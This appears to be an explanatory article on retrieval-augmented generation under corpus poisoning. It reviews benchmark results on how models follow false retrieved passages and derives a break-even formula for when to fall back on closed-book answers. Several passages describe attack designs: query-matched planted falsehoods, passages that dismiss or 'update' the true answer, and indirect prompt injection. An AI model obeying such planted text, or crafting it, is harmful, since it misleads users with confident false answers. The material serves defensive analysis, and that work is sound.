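# Choosing between a language model's own knowledge and retrieved evidence when the retrieval corpus may be corrupted

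## The sources a model can answer from, and how each can fail

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can answer a factual question from what it learned in training or from documents that a search component retrieves when the question arrives. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Chatbots that search the web before replying use it, as do assistants that answer from a company's own files.

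Retrieval usually raises a model's accuracy when the documents are sound, but can lower it below the model's unaided level when they are not. *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) measured both effects on four-option exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 42.3% right with no documents, 98.6% with accurate ones, and about 27% with documents that asserted a plausible wrong answer, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. The last two figures are extremes, because each accurate document restated a test question along with its answer, and every document the model saw in the corrupted condition was corrupted. Real collections lie somewhere in between.

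### From question to answer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training also encodes facts in the parameters, and these facts are called parametric knowledge. For example, a model with no documents can answer that Tokyo Disneyland opened in 1983 because its training text made that answer likely, even though the model doesn't store any sentence about the park. Nobody can look up where a piece of parametric knowledge came from, and changing it takes more training.

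Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* and proposed it partly as a remedy for those two drawbacks. Their system draws on a corpus, or body of documents, which they made by splitting a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.

A retriever then looks for the passages closest to the question. In the design they used, a neural network called an encoder turns every passage, once and in advance, into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. A second encoder turns the question about Tokyo Disneyland into a vector too. A passage's relevance score is the dot product of its vector and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A passage on the park's history should score far higher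 than one on Italian hill towns.

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores (the "top-k"), where k is often five. It puts these passages and the question in the prompt, the text the model reads before writing its answer.

Lewis and colleagues combined the passages by an explicit rule. In one version of their system, the probability of an answer y to a question x was a weighted average over the retrieved passages z:

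p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here p(z | x) is the relevance score turned into a probability, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that the model gives answer y after reading passage z. A passage with twice the relevance weight counted twice as much. Many later systems, including the one in *RAGStress*, put all the passages into a single prompt without a formula for weighting them. The model weights them through tendencies it learned in training, a process Yang and colleagues call implicit arbitration.

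On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a model with 11 billion parameters and no retrieval scored 34.5%, while the RAG system, whose answer-writing model had 400 million, scored 44.5%. Lewis and colleagues also tested the system with Wikipedia from December 2016 and December 2018, asking it who held 82 world leadership posts whose holders had changed between those dates. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders with the 2016 Wikipedia. Because the answers depend on the documents, an operator can update the system by replacing them, without retraining. For the same reason, outdated documents lead to outdated answers, and anyone who can edit the documents can change what the system answers.

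### Three candidate answers

A language model with a retrieval corpus can produce more than one answer to the same question. The closed-book answer, also called the parametric answer, comes from the model alone. The model gives the text-only answer after reading the retrieved passages. Some systems also retrieve images and can give a third answer based on both text and images.

In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) generate three separate answers to every question before choosing among them: one from the model's own knowledge, one using five text passages with their titles and web addresses, and one that also uses an image with its caption and source page. Generating them separately matters because an answer written after the model has read the passages doesn't show what it would have written without them.

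Their opening example is about Tokyo Disneyland. One retrieved passage supports the correct answer, but another passage and an image suggest that the park opened in 1979 near Paris. Everything retrieved is on topic. A system that simply merges it may confidently answer "1979", even if the model would have answered correctly without retrieval.

### Why relevance says nothing about truth

A retriever that ranks by similarity cannot keep false passages out, because it does not check whether they are true. Two passages that differ only in the year, 1979 in one and 1983 in the other, have almost the same vector and so almost the same score. The score also ignores where a passage came from. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) points out that a peer-reviewed clinical guideline and an AI-written post on the same subject can get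 similar scores. In the paper's small test, 10 false medical documents in a corpus of 120 took 32% of the top-five places over ten questions. The false documents were written to closely match the questions, which is also what an attacker would do.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, found that retrievers' scores can fail even at the simpler task of identifying a passage that contains an answer. Most of the retrievers they tested scored a passage with the answer higher than a near-identical one without it. But the scores also rose with surface features such as brevity and exact word matches, which could outweigh the presence of the answer. When a short passage had several of these features but no answer, and the other passage had the true answer among unrelated sentences, every retriever scored the true evidence higher less than 10% of the time. When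 the short passage also contained a false answer, the retrievers scored it higher in every case. The pairs were built to be hard, so these rates should not be expected in an ordinary corpus. More worryingly, GPT-4o models given the false passage did worse than the same models given no document.

Irrelevant passages are a separate and more common problem. *After Retrieval, Before Generation* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 34% of the top ten Google results for the Natural Questions dataset, and 50% for PopQA, had no bearing on the answer. *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that irrelevant passages can also make a model perform worse than it would without retrieval. A better retriever would leave out these passages, which make no false claim about the answer, but it may rank a fluently written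 false passage higher.

### How a corpus becomes corrupted

Corruption means any false content in the retrieved evidence, whatever its cause. Much of it is accidental and builds up long before anyone attacks the corpus. Yang and colleagues list the ordinary causes: outdated values left in place after a policy change, data entry mistakes, misread digits in scanned tables, old versions accumulating alongside new ones, and sources that state the same fact differently. Lewis and colleagues warned in 2020 that Wikipedia, or any other external source, would probably never be entirely factual.

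Poisoning is corruption that someone plants on purpose to change answers. Usage varies here. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), keeps "poisoning attacks" for interference with a model's training, and its main text uses "knowledge base poisoning" for false material planted in a RAG system's documents. The second sense is the one that matters for retrieval. Planted text need not be crude. Eletter and colleagues sort theirs into four kinds:

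- an altered fact, such as Marie Curie's chemistry prize moved from 1911 to 1913
- a flat contradiction of the sound evidence
- a misleading selection, such as a drug trial reported without its caveats
- an invention, such as a report credited to a council that does not exist

For a defender, the main difference between accidental errors and an attack is where the errors fall. Typing mistakes can appear anywhere in the corpus, usually on pages relevant to few questions. An attacker chooses a question first and writes text designed to be retrieved for it, so a tiny amount of text can determine the model's answer.

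Attackers can also plant instructions in retrieved pages. A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved pages through the same channel, as text, so a sentence in a page can work as a command, for instance to suppress a source or recommend a product. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and puts knowledge base poisoning in the same category, but the two need different defences. A planted instruction changes the model's task, so the remedy is to stop retrieved text from acting as a command. NIST mentions filtering instructions out of third-party material and training models to rank instructions by who gave them. Because a planted falsehood doesn't change the task, a system that ignored every instruction in its documents would still repeat a false statement such as "Tokyo Disneyland opened in 1979". The difficulty of choosing between sources comes from falsehoods, whether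 planted or accidental.

### How the closed-book answer fails

A model that answers from its own knowledge instead of the retrieved documents avoids the risk of a corrupted corpus, but it can still make errors of its own. How often it does so depends on the model and the subject.

The model may never have learned the fact. Dai and colleagues cite the processor in the iPhone 16, a phone that did not exist when the training text of many models ended in 2023. The fact may also have changed since training, as with the latest winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies updated information as a common cause of conflict between models' knowledge and the documents they read.

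A model can also misremember facts that its training text covered well. Lewis and colleagues ran a generator without retrieval, and it placed the middle ear "between the middle ear and the nose". A reader can easily see that this is wrong, but would have trouble noticing a wrong year in a fluent sentence.

Finally, the training text may be false. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) lists misinformation in training corpora among the usual sources of conflict, and an attacker who controls part of the training data can insert it. If the training texts contradict one another, a model may give different answers to similar questions, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) calls intra-memory conflict.

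Comparing a model's closed-book answer with a retrieved passage can't catch every error. Developers train models on much the same web pages that retrievers search, so an old, widely copied error can appear in both the training data and the retrieval corpus. The closed-book answer and the passage will then contain the same error.

### The decision

A knowledge conflict, as Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) use the term in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, is a disagreement between what the model learned and the retrieved evidence. Retrieved passages can also contradict each other, which *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) and other works call inter-context conflict. A conflict shows that at least one side is wrong, but not which one. Dai and colleagues set out the possible situations and the best response to each, and built a test set of 36,266 questions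 around them.

| Closed-book knowledge | Retrieved evidence | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Use both |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the closed-book answer |
| Wrong or missing | Right | Follow the evidence |
| Wrong or missing | Wrong | Decline to answer |

The iPhone question can fall in either of the last two rows. A model from 2023 that retrieves an accurate page can answer "A18". If the page has been altered to read "A17", neither the model's own knowledge nor the page contains the correct answer. Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the sources do not settle the question. Some systems abstain more widely. *ReCon* (2026) describes earlier work that calibrates a model to abstain whenever the retrieved passages contain conflicting answers.

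The truth is known in the table, but a live system has to act on probabilities. The central one is the corruption probability, π, which is the probability that the evidence retrieved for a given question contains false content that bears on the answer. If the question is when Tokyo Disneyland opened, a wrong ticket price in a retrieved passage does not count as corruption.

π is different from the corrupted share, which is the fraction of documents that are corrupted, either in the corpus or in the retrieved set. Suppose an attacker plants five false passages about the park in a corpus of 21 million. The corrupted share of the corpus is about one in four million. If the retriever ranks all five at the top for the question about the opening year, π for that question is close to 1, but the attack leaves π unchanged for nearly every other question. The corrupted share can also differ between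 the corpus and the retrieved set. In one condition of *RAGStress*, corrupted documents made up 92% of the corpus (12 for every clean one) but about 79% of what the retriever returned. Half of the corrupted versions left the correct answer unchanged.

Fallback means discarding the retrieved evidence and giving the closed-book answer. A gate or router is a component that makes such choices for each question. Fallback reduces the risk from corrupted evidence, but the model's own knowledge may also be wrong. Eletter and colleagues describe a case about a man named William Post in which their system rightly rejected a manipulated image, then fell back on a closed-book answer that got details of his life wrong.

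Whether to use the retrieved documents depends on how likely they are to be sound and how good the model's own answer is. Corruption in the corpus does not affect the closed-book answer, but the expected score of the retrieved answer falls as π, the probability that the evidence is corrupted, rises. If retrieval helps when the evidence is sound and hurts when it is corrupted, the two answers have equal expected scores at some value of π. Above this break-even probability, π*, the closed-book answer has the higher expected score.

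## What models do when they are left to weigh the sources themselves

The break-even probability depends on how much worse a model's answers get when the retrieved evidence is false. If a model could ignore every false passage, reading one would not make its answers worse, and retrieval would be worth using however corrupted the corpus was. Systems that put all the passages into one prompt in effect rely on the model to ignore the false ones.

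Early experiments gave conflicting results about what models do. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes the two best known. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues found that models tended to keep their own answer when a passage contradicted it, particularly if the passage was about familiar people or places. Xie and colleagues, publishing in 2024, found that models often switched to the passage's answer if the passage was coherent and convincing. In tests from 2026, most models followed false passages much of the time, but some did so far more than others.

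### Five models, one set of corrupted documents

*RAGStress* allows the most direct comparison between models. Yang and colleagues tested five models on 700 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, under 15 conditions, for a total of 52,500 answers. The conditions were no documents, clean documents only, the whole mixed corpus, and 12 kinds of corrupted document, one kind at a time. The retriever used the same index throughout and returned up to five documents per question. The prompt did not warn the models that a document might be wrong, so the results show their default behaviour.

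The 12 kinds came from four types of corruption, each at a "subtle", "moderate" and "obvious" level of severity:

- Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a wrong one and keeps the authoritative tone.
- Contradiction leaves the right answer in place but adds a statement that a different answer is correct.
- A numeric typo drops, adds or swaps a digit in the answer's text, while the document still points to the right option.
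- "Relevance poisoning" adds two or three sentences on another subject. Despite its name, it makes no false claim about the answer.

Typos and off-topic sentences reduced accuracy far less than false answers did. On average, typos lowered the models' accuracy by 3.5 to 10 percentage points compared with clean documents, and off-topic sentences lowered it by less than 5. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, with the two corruption columns averaged over the three severities.

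| Model | No documents | Clean | Factual corruption | Contradiction | Mixed corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 81.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 91.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 74.7 |

All five models were nearly perfect with clean documents, so testing only on a clean corpus would not have shown how they differ. With factual corruption, their scores ranged from 27% to 75%. Every model scored lower than it had with no documents, although Claude Opus 4.6 lost only about four points.

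The closed-book scores did not predict this. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 without documents, but scored 45 points lower than Claude when the documents were false. Closed-book accuracy measures how many answers a model has learned, not how readily it gives them up when a document disagrees. That tendency is separate, though it also comes from training. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model to follow instructions changed how much it relied on the text in its prompt.

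Newer models show the same pattern. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 11 model configurations 10,932 medical questions, first alone and then with one false sentence supporting a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, scored highest without the false sentence, at 83.5%, but with it got 65% of the questions it had first answered correctly wrong. GPT-5.4 at a medium setting started two points lower and lost 36% of its correct answers. An operator who doubts the corpus therefore can't pick the safest model from a ranking of how much models know.

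The *RAGStress* figures are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a real system will fail. Claude 3 Haiku wrote all the corrupted documents, and two of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4, belong to the same family. That might have helped Opus 4.6 spot the corrupted documents, but Sonnet 4 still lost nearly half its accuracy. The models had probably also seen many MMLU questions in training, which would raise their closed-book scores.

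### What makes a false passage persuasive

In *RAGStress*, moderate contradictions did more harm than subtle or obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4 got 56% right with subtle contradictions, 41% with moderate ones and 56% with obvious ones. Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.1 8B also scored lowest with moderate contradictions, while Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 88% and 90% at all three levels.

Severity here meant how assertive the added statement was. A subtle contradiction was hedged, and an obvious one was bold and unqualified. A hedged statement may be too weak to displace the answer already in the document, and a very bold one may look out of place next to it, which would leave the moderate version as the most believable. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Nobody checked the severity labels against human judgement either, so the dip may partly come from how Claude 3 Haiku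 wrote the moderate versions. It is still a reason to include believable errors in a test as well as glaring ones. (ClashEval, an earlier benchmark, also graded its conflicts instead of treating text as simply true or false.)

More surprisingly, in the same results, Claude Sonnet 4 did worse at moderate severity with contradictions (41%) than with factual corruption (53%). The contradictory documents contained both the right answer and a contradiction of it, while the factually corrupted ones no longer contained the right answer at all.

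In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) studied this effect as a form of attack. A planted passage that named the true answer and dismissed it succeeded about 17 percentage points more often than one that only asserted the false answer, even though naming the true answer might be expected to remind the model of it. That figure is an average over three question sets and four models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash). Unlike a bare assertion, the dismissal gives the model a reason to drop its own answer.

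The effect was weaker on stronger models. The full attack succeeded 83.5% of the time on a group of four smaller or cheaper models, but 53.2% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. Another kind of false passage, which presents the true answer as out of date, showed a smaller drop, from 76.5% on the first group to 64.7% on the second. On GPT-5.5 it succeeded between 69% and 91% of the time, depending on the question set. These rates count any response that contains the false answer, possibly including responses that mention it only to reject it.

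The "out of date" result matters most for a defender. A model can check a claim that something was never true against what it learned in training, but it can't do the same for a claim that something has changed since then. A defence that compares passages with the model's own knowledge will therefore be weakest on questions about recent changes, where people most need retrieval. It will need other evidence, such as who published the update and whether independent sources report it.

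### When sound and false passages arrive together

A retriever seldom returns only false documents. For the mixed-corpus column in the table, the retriever searched clean and corrupted documents together. Most of the documents it returned were corrupted, but every model did far better than with factual corruption alone. This is probably in part because the other three types of corruption leave the right answer in the document.

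The column also shows that the same corpus can be worth searching for one model but not another. Compared with no documents, the mixed corpus raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 32 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 16 and DeepSeek R1 by 14. Claude Sonnet 4 lost four points, and Qwen3-32B lost one or two, which is within the margin of error. The break-even probability therefore depends on both the model and the corpus, so an operator who changes the model has to estimate it again.

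A model that scores well on a mixed corpus may still score poorly when every document gives a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored within a point of each other on the mixed corpus, but 22 points apart when every document was wrong. The mixed corpus resembles one with scattered accidental errors, while the all-wrong corpus resembles the result of a targeted attack.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, varied the number of false passages directly. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, first without documents and then with three passages, of which none, one, two or all were false. The main measure was the parametric override rate. If W is the set of questions a model answers correctly on its own, and E is the subset of W that it gets wrong after reading the passages, then

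override rate = |E| / |W|

GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly on its own and Llama 49. Their override rates were as follows.

| False passages out of three | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

The rate rises gradually, with no sharp threshold. Llama's drop in the last row amounts to about one question. In one of Yigit-Sert's examples of an override, a model was asked how many neurons the human brain has. It answered 86 billion on its own and with clean passages, but 97 billion when two of the three passages were false.

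The first row is surprising because over a third of the answers went from right to wrong even though the passages came from Wikipedia and nobody had tampered with them. An automatic search had picked the passages, and some may not have contained the answer. Yigit-Sert's confidence scores fit this explanation. They run from 0 for a hedged answer to 2 for an assertive one, and GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with clean ones. Since the scale stops at 2, its wrong answers with clean passages must have averaged 0.4 or less, so most of them were hedged. False passages therefore added errors and also turned hesitant errors into confident ones, which a user is less likely to question.

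The override rate alone isn't enough to decide whether to retrieve. It covers only the right answers that retrieval spoils, and a system with a high override rate could still gain overall if retrieval corrects a larger number of wrong answers.

The order of the passages can matter as much as their number. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters (three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B), using only questions that a model answered correctly on its own. When given a single false passage, the models chose its answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a true passage reduced this to 3.9% if the true passage came first, but only to 38.1% if the false one did. The first passage was also the closest to the question in the prompt, so either position or closeness could explain the gap. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual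 Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that models favour earlier evidence, in a test of seven models that included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the position of the planted passage made almost no difference in the *DenialRAG* tests on Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Where order matters, a false passage written to match the question has an advantage, because it may well be ranked first.

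*MisleadQA* also tested passages that stated a correct fact about the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage in 2016 for a question about 2015. These passages contain nothing false, so they do not count as corruption, but on their own they led the models to the wrong answer 29.3% of the time. Without one model, OLMo 2 13B, the figure is 20.6%. Adding the right passage cut the error rate to under 1%, since the two passages do not contradict each other.

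One accurate passage helps more on some tasks than on others. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, found that a single helpful document among adversarial ones substantially improved six models' answers to health questions. In *MedMisBench*, average accuracy recovered to 70.5% when each question came with a true sentence supporting the right option and a false sentence supporting each wrong one.

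*DRNOISE* (2026) suggests the opposite. It tested research agents, in which a model runs several searches before it answers. One misleading document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 percentage points for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7%, although it had retrieved the truth in all 100 tasks checked. It also ran fewer searches, 4.5 on average instead of 7.1, which suggests it stopped looking once it had found a ready-made answer. In *MedMisBench*, the true sentence was as short and direct as the false ones. Retrieving the truth may not be enough when a model has to piece it together from several documents and a single document states the falsehood outright.

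### Instructions to use only the documents

Operators often tell a model to answer only from the retrieved text, to stop it from making things up. But this also prevents the model from using its own knowledge as a safeguard against corrupted text. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the resulting harm in a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop. The model had to answer from three passages or reply "Not enough information".

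With no passages and permission to use its own knowledge, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. With clean retrieved passages it answered 77.6% correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages it declined to answer in all 147 runs. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team when it had no passages, but said it had too little information when the search had missed the answer. The test used only 37 distinct questions, all about well-known subjects, so the six-point gap between the first two figures is weak evidence about other collections. The result with irrelevant passages is clearer, because the instruction stopped the model from using answers it knew.

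Fasolino then edited the passages to make them false. Among questions the model had answered correctly with the original passages, it failed on 35.7% after one passage was altered, 54.0% after two and 72.0% after all three. Many of these failures were refusals. The model repeated the planted false claim in at most 23.5% of its answers, while the share in which it declined to commit to an answer rose from 31% with no altered passages to 63% with three. More than half of the answers that repeated the planted claim also said that the information was insufficient, so a refusal does not show that the model rejected the claim.

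*MisleadQA* gave its six models a similar instruction, to use only passages that applied to the question and to abstain if there were none or if they conflicted. This halved the errors from true passages about the wrong year, place or person, from 29.3% to 15.1%, but correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0% because the models abstained most of the time. The instruction barely helped against a false passage with nothing to contradict it. The models still gave the wrong answer the passage suggested 69.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% before. Using such a passage is consistent with the instruction, since it appears to apply to the question. Even with a single true passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

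Whether a model should follow the documents depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks what a contract says wants the contract's answer, even if the contract is mistaken, while someone who asks when a park opened wants the true date. Sun and colleagues kept the conflicts the same and changed the task, telling models to copy a sentence from a passage, answer from the passage alone, answer from their own knowledge alone, or report both views. Conflict hardly affected copying but hurt performance on the other tasks in all six models tested: Mistral-7B, two sizes of OLMo 2, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and GPT-5.2.

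GPT-5.2 had trouble using only the source it was told to use, whether that was the passage or its own knowledge. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 33.7% with a plausible passage that disagreed and 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that matched its beliefs. These scores measure whether the model used the source it was told to use, not whether its answer was true, because many of the questions had more than one defensible answer. They show that an instruction changes how much the model relies on each source but doesn't fully exclude either. Getting the model's closed-book answer therefore requires generating it separately, without the passage, rather than telling the model to disregard what it has just read.

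### Whether reasoning models resist better

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If this made them reliably harder to mislead, an operator could let them read doubtful documents and restrict weaker models to trusted ones.

*The SMeL Test* (2025) found that models could correctly say which of several sources was better but did not consistently act on that judgement when they used the sources. This gap was much smaller in reasoning models, and it disappeared in some of them.

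The *RAGStress* results are less encouraging. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models that the benchmark lists as tuned for reasoning, did better than Claude Sonnet 4 with contradictions and on the mixed corpus. With factual corruption, it got 50.4% right, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 and far behind Claude Opus 4.6. Reasoning seems to have helped when the documents conflicted, but not when they all supported the wrong answer. However, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

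In *MedMisBench*, Zhou and colleagues ran the same models at two levels of reasoning effort. More effort made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly more resistant to a false medical claim, but made Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite easier to mislead. A likely reason for the mixed results is that longer reasoning gives the model no facts beyond its training and the prompt, and if it accepts the false claim early on, the later steps build on it.

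Models also fail after they have noticed a problem. In a separate test, *MisleadQA* asked its six models whether a passage about the wrong year, place or person applied to the question. The models correctly said that it did not 62% of the time. Even on those questions, they chose the passage's wrong answer 20% of the time when they had to answer from it. The models were not reasoning before they answered, and the two requests were separate, so a model may have missed the mismatch the second time. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) found a similar gap when assistants had to use conflicting records of a user's preferences. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised the conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their confidence or asked the user to clarify.

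In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) conclude from the same gap that the model that writes the final answer should never read untrusted text. In their design, separate agents extract the evidence and compare the sources before another agent writes the answer, which cut attack success by 92.4% compared with an undefended system. Current results support this caution more than they support trusting a model because it reasons. Before relying on any model to read a doubtful corpus, an operator can measure its resistance to false passages by comparing its answers to the same questions when it is given no passages, sound passages and false passages.

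## Working out when retrieval is worth the risk

Calculating the break-even probability requires testing the model under three conditions. Let p be its accuracy with no passages (closed-book), c its accuracy with sound ("clean") passages, and d its accuracy with corrupted ones. As before, π is the probability that the evidence for the question is corrupted.

### The break-even formula

A system that always uses the retrieved passages gets clean evidence with probability 1 − π and corrupted evidence with probability π. Its expected accuracy is

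(1 − π)c + πd

A system that ignores the passages has an expected accuracy of p, whatever π is. Setting the two equal and solving for π gives the break-even probability:

π* = (c − p) / (c − d)

The numerator is the gain in accuracy from retrieval when the evidence is clean. The denominator is the fall in accuracy from clean to corrupted evidence, which equals that gain plus p − d, the loss from using corrupted evidence instead of answering closed-book. So π* is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. It is 0.5 if they are equal and 0.25 if the loss is three times the gain.

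Qwen3-32B is close to the second case. In *RAGStress*, Yang and colleagues measured its accuracy at 83.1% with no documents, 100% with clean ones and 29.9% with factually corrupted ones. The gain from clean documents is 16.9 points and the loss from corrupted ones is 53.2, so π* is 16.9 / 70.1, or about 0.24. Retrieval has an expected accuracy of 93% if π is 0.1, ten points above the closed-book answer, and 72% if π is 0.4, eleven points below it.

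Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's model for calculating the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have the same expected benefit. Falling back on the language model's own knowledge is like treating the patient, because it helps if the retrieved evidence is corrupted but wastes good evidence if it is not.

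The formula works for any score, not only accuracy. Eletter and colleagues score multi-sentence answers from 0 to 1 by how strongly trusted evidence supports them. Their GPT-4o-mini system, which reads text and an image, averaged 0.908 with clean text and 0.490 with polluted text. If its closed-book answers scored 0.70, for example, π* would be about 0.5.

Sometimes one choice is better at every value of π. If d is higher than p, retrieval is better even when the evidence is corrupted, so the system should never fall back on its closed-book answer. This was true of Claude Opus 4.6 in *RAGStress*, where it scored about 11 points higher with contradictory documents than with no documents.

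If p is higher than c, the system should never retrieve, even from a clean corpus. Fasolino's small system seems to be such a case. It scored six points lower with clean passages than with none, because its instructions did not allow the model to use its own knowledge even when the search had missed the answer. An operator in this position should fix the search or the instructions before worrying about corruption.

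### Break-even values for five models

Yang and colleagues report accuracies, not break-even probabilities. The last column below comes from putting their figures for factual corruption into the formula.

| Model | Gain with clean evidence (points) | Loss with corrupted evidence (points) | π* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 53.2 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.7 | 34.5 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 0.46 |
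| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3 | 15.1 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.1 | 3.9 | 0.84 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 both have high thresholds, but for different reasons. Llama answers only 42% of the questions correctly on its own, so false documents can't lower its accuracy much. Claude answers far more correctly on its own, but false documents seldom mislead it. A high threshold therefore doesn't mean that a system is safe. If π is 0.7, retrieval is the better choice for both models, but Llama would answer about 49% of the questions correctly and Claude about 82%.

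These thresholds are probably too high for ordinary collections, because the benchmark's clean documents contained the answers, which inflates c. If Qwen's accuracy with clean evidence were 90% instead of 100%, its threshold would fall from 0.24 to 0.11. The same change would lower Llama's only from 0.79 to 0.76. Models that already know most of the answers gain little from retrieval, so a small error in c changes their threshold a lot. The models had probably also seen some of the questions in training, which would inflate p, and correcting for that would raise the thresholds.

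Sampling error also makes the thresholds uncertain. With 700 questions, the margin of error on Qwen's closed-book score alone means its threshold could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.28, so we can't distinguish it from Claude Sonnet 4's. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 0.72 to 0.96.

### Why no fixed rule suits every corpus

On a graph with π on the horizontal axis, the closed-book answer is a flat line at height p, and the retrieved answer is a straight line that falls from c to d. The two lines cross at π*. A system that always uses the same source stays on one line even where the other is higher.

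Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, prove a more general version. Any method that treats the evidence the same way in every corpus has an expected score that is a straight line in π, as long as the clean and corrupted evidence themselves stay the same in kind. The best achievable score at each π is the highest of all these lines, so it forms a curve that bends upwards. A single line can match that curve over part of the range at most, unless one method is best everywhere. (Their paper uses π for the probability that the evidence is right, the reverse of the meaning here.)

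The test used questions about a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Each question came with either right or wrong evidence, and the score was the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the evidence or left the choice to the model scored 64 to 72 with right evidence and −57 to −74 with wrong evidence. Two methods that started from the model's own knowledge avoided such low scores with wrong evidence, but scored only 40 and 1 with right evidence.

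Pham Van and Tran then built a system that takes the share of correct evidence as a setting. When given the true share, it beat the best fixed method by 21 to 26 points if half or less of the evidence was correct. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 4 to 12 points. The lead shrank towards zero as the share of correct evidence approached 100%, because following the evidence is already the best policy when nearly all of it is correct.

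The advantage of Pham Van and Tran's system also depends on the model knowing something about the subject. On a set of housing law questions, where Qwen's own answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0, while a method that just read the documents scored 11.4. When almost all the evidence is wrong, ignoring it can work better than using the system. In ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contain a deliberate error, a method that never read them scored −9.5 with Llama, compared with −29.1 for the system.

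### When a planted answer does extra harm

So far every wrong answer has carried the same penalty. Raising that penalty equally for all of them doesn't change π*, because it lowers each source's score in proportion to its errors.

A planted answer can be worse than an ordinary mistake because the attacker chose it for its effect. For example, if an assistant gives out a planted phone number for a bank, the caller may reach a fraudster rather than just the wrong number they would get if the assistant had recalled it incorrectly.

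Let h be the extra harm of a planted answer, measured in units of one correct answer, and let a be the probability that the system gives the planted answer when the evidence is corrupted. The expected score with corrupted evidence falls from d to d − ha, and the break-even probability becomes

π* = (c − p) / (c − d + ha)

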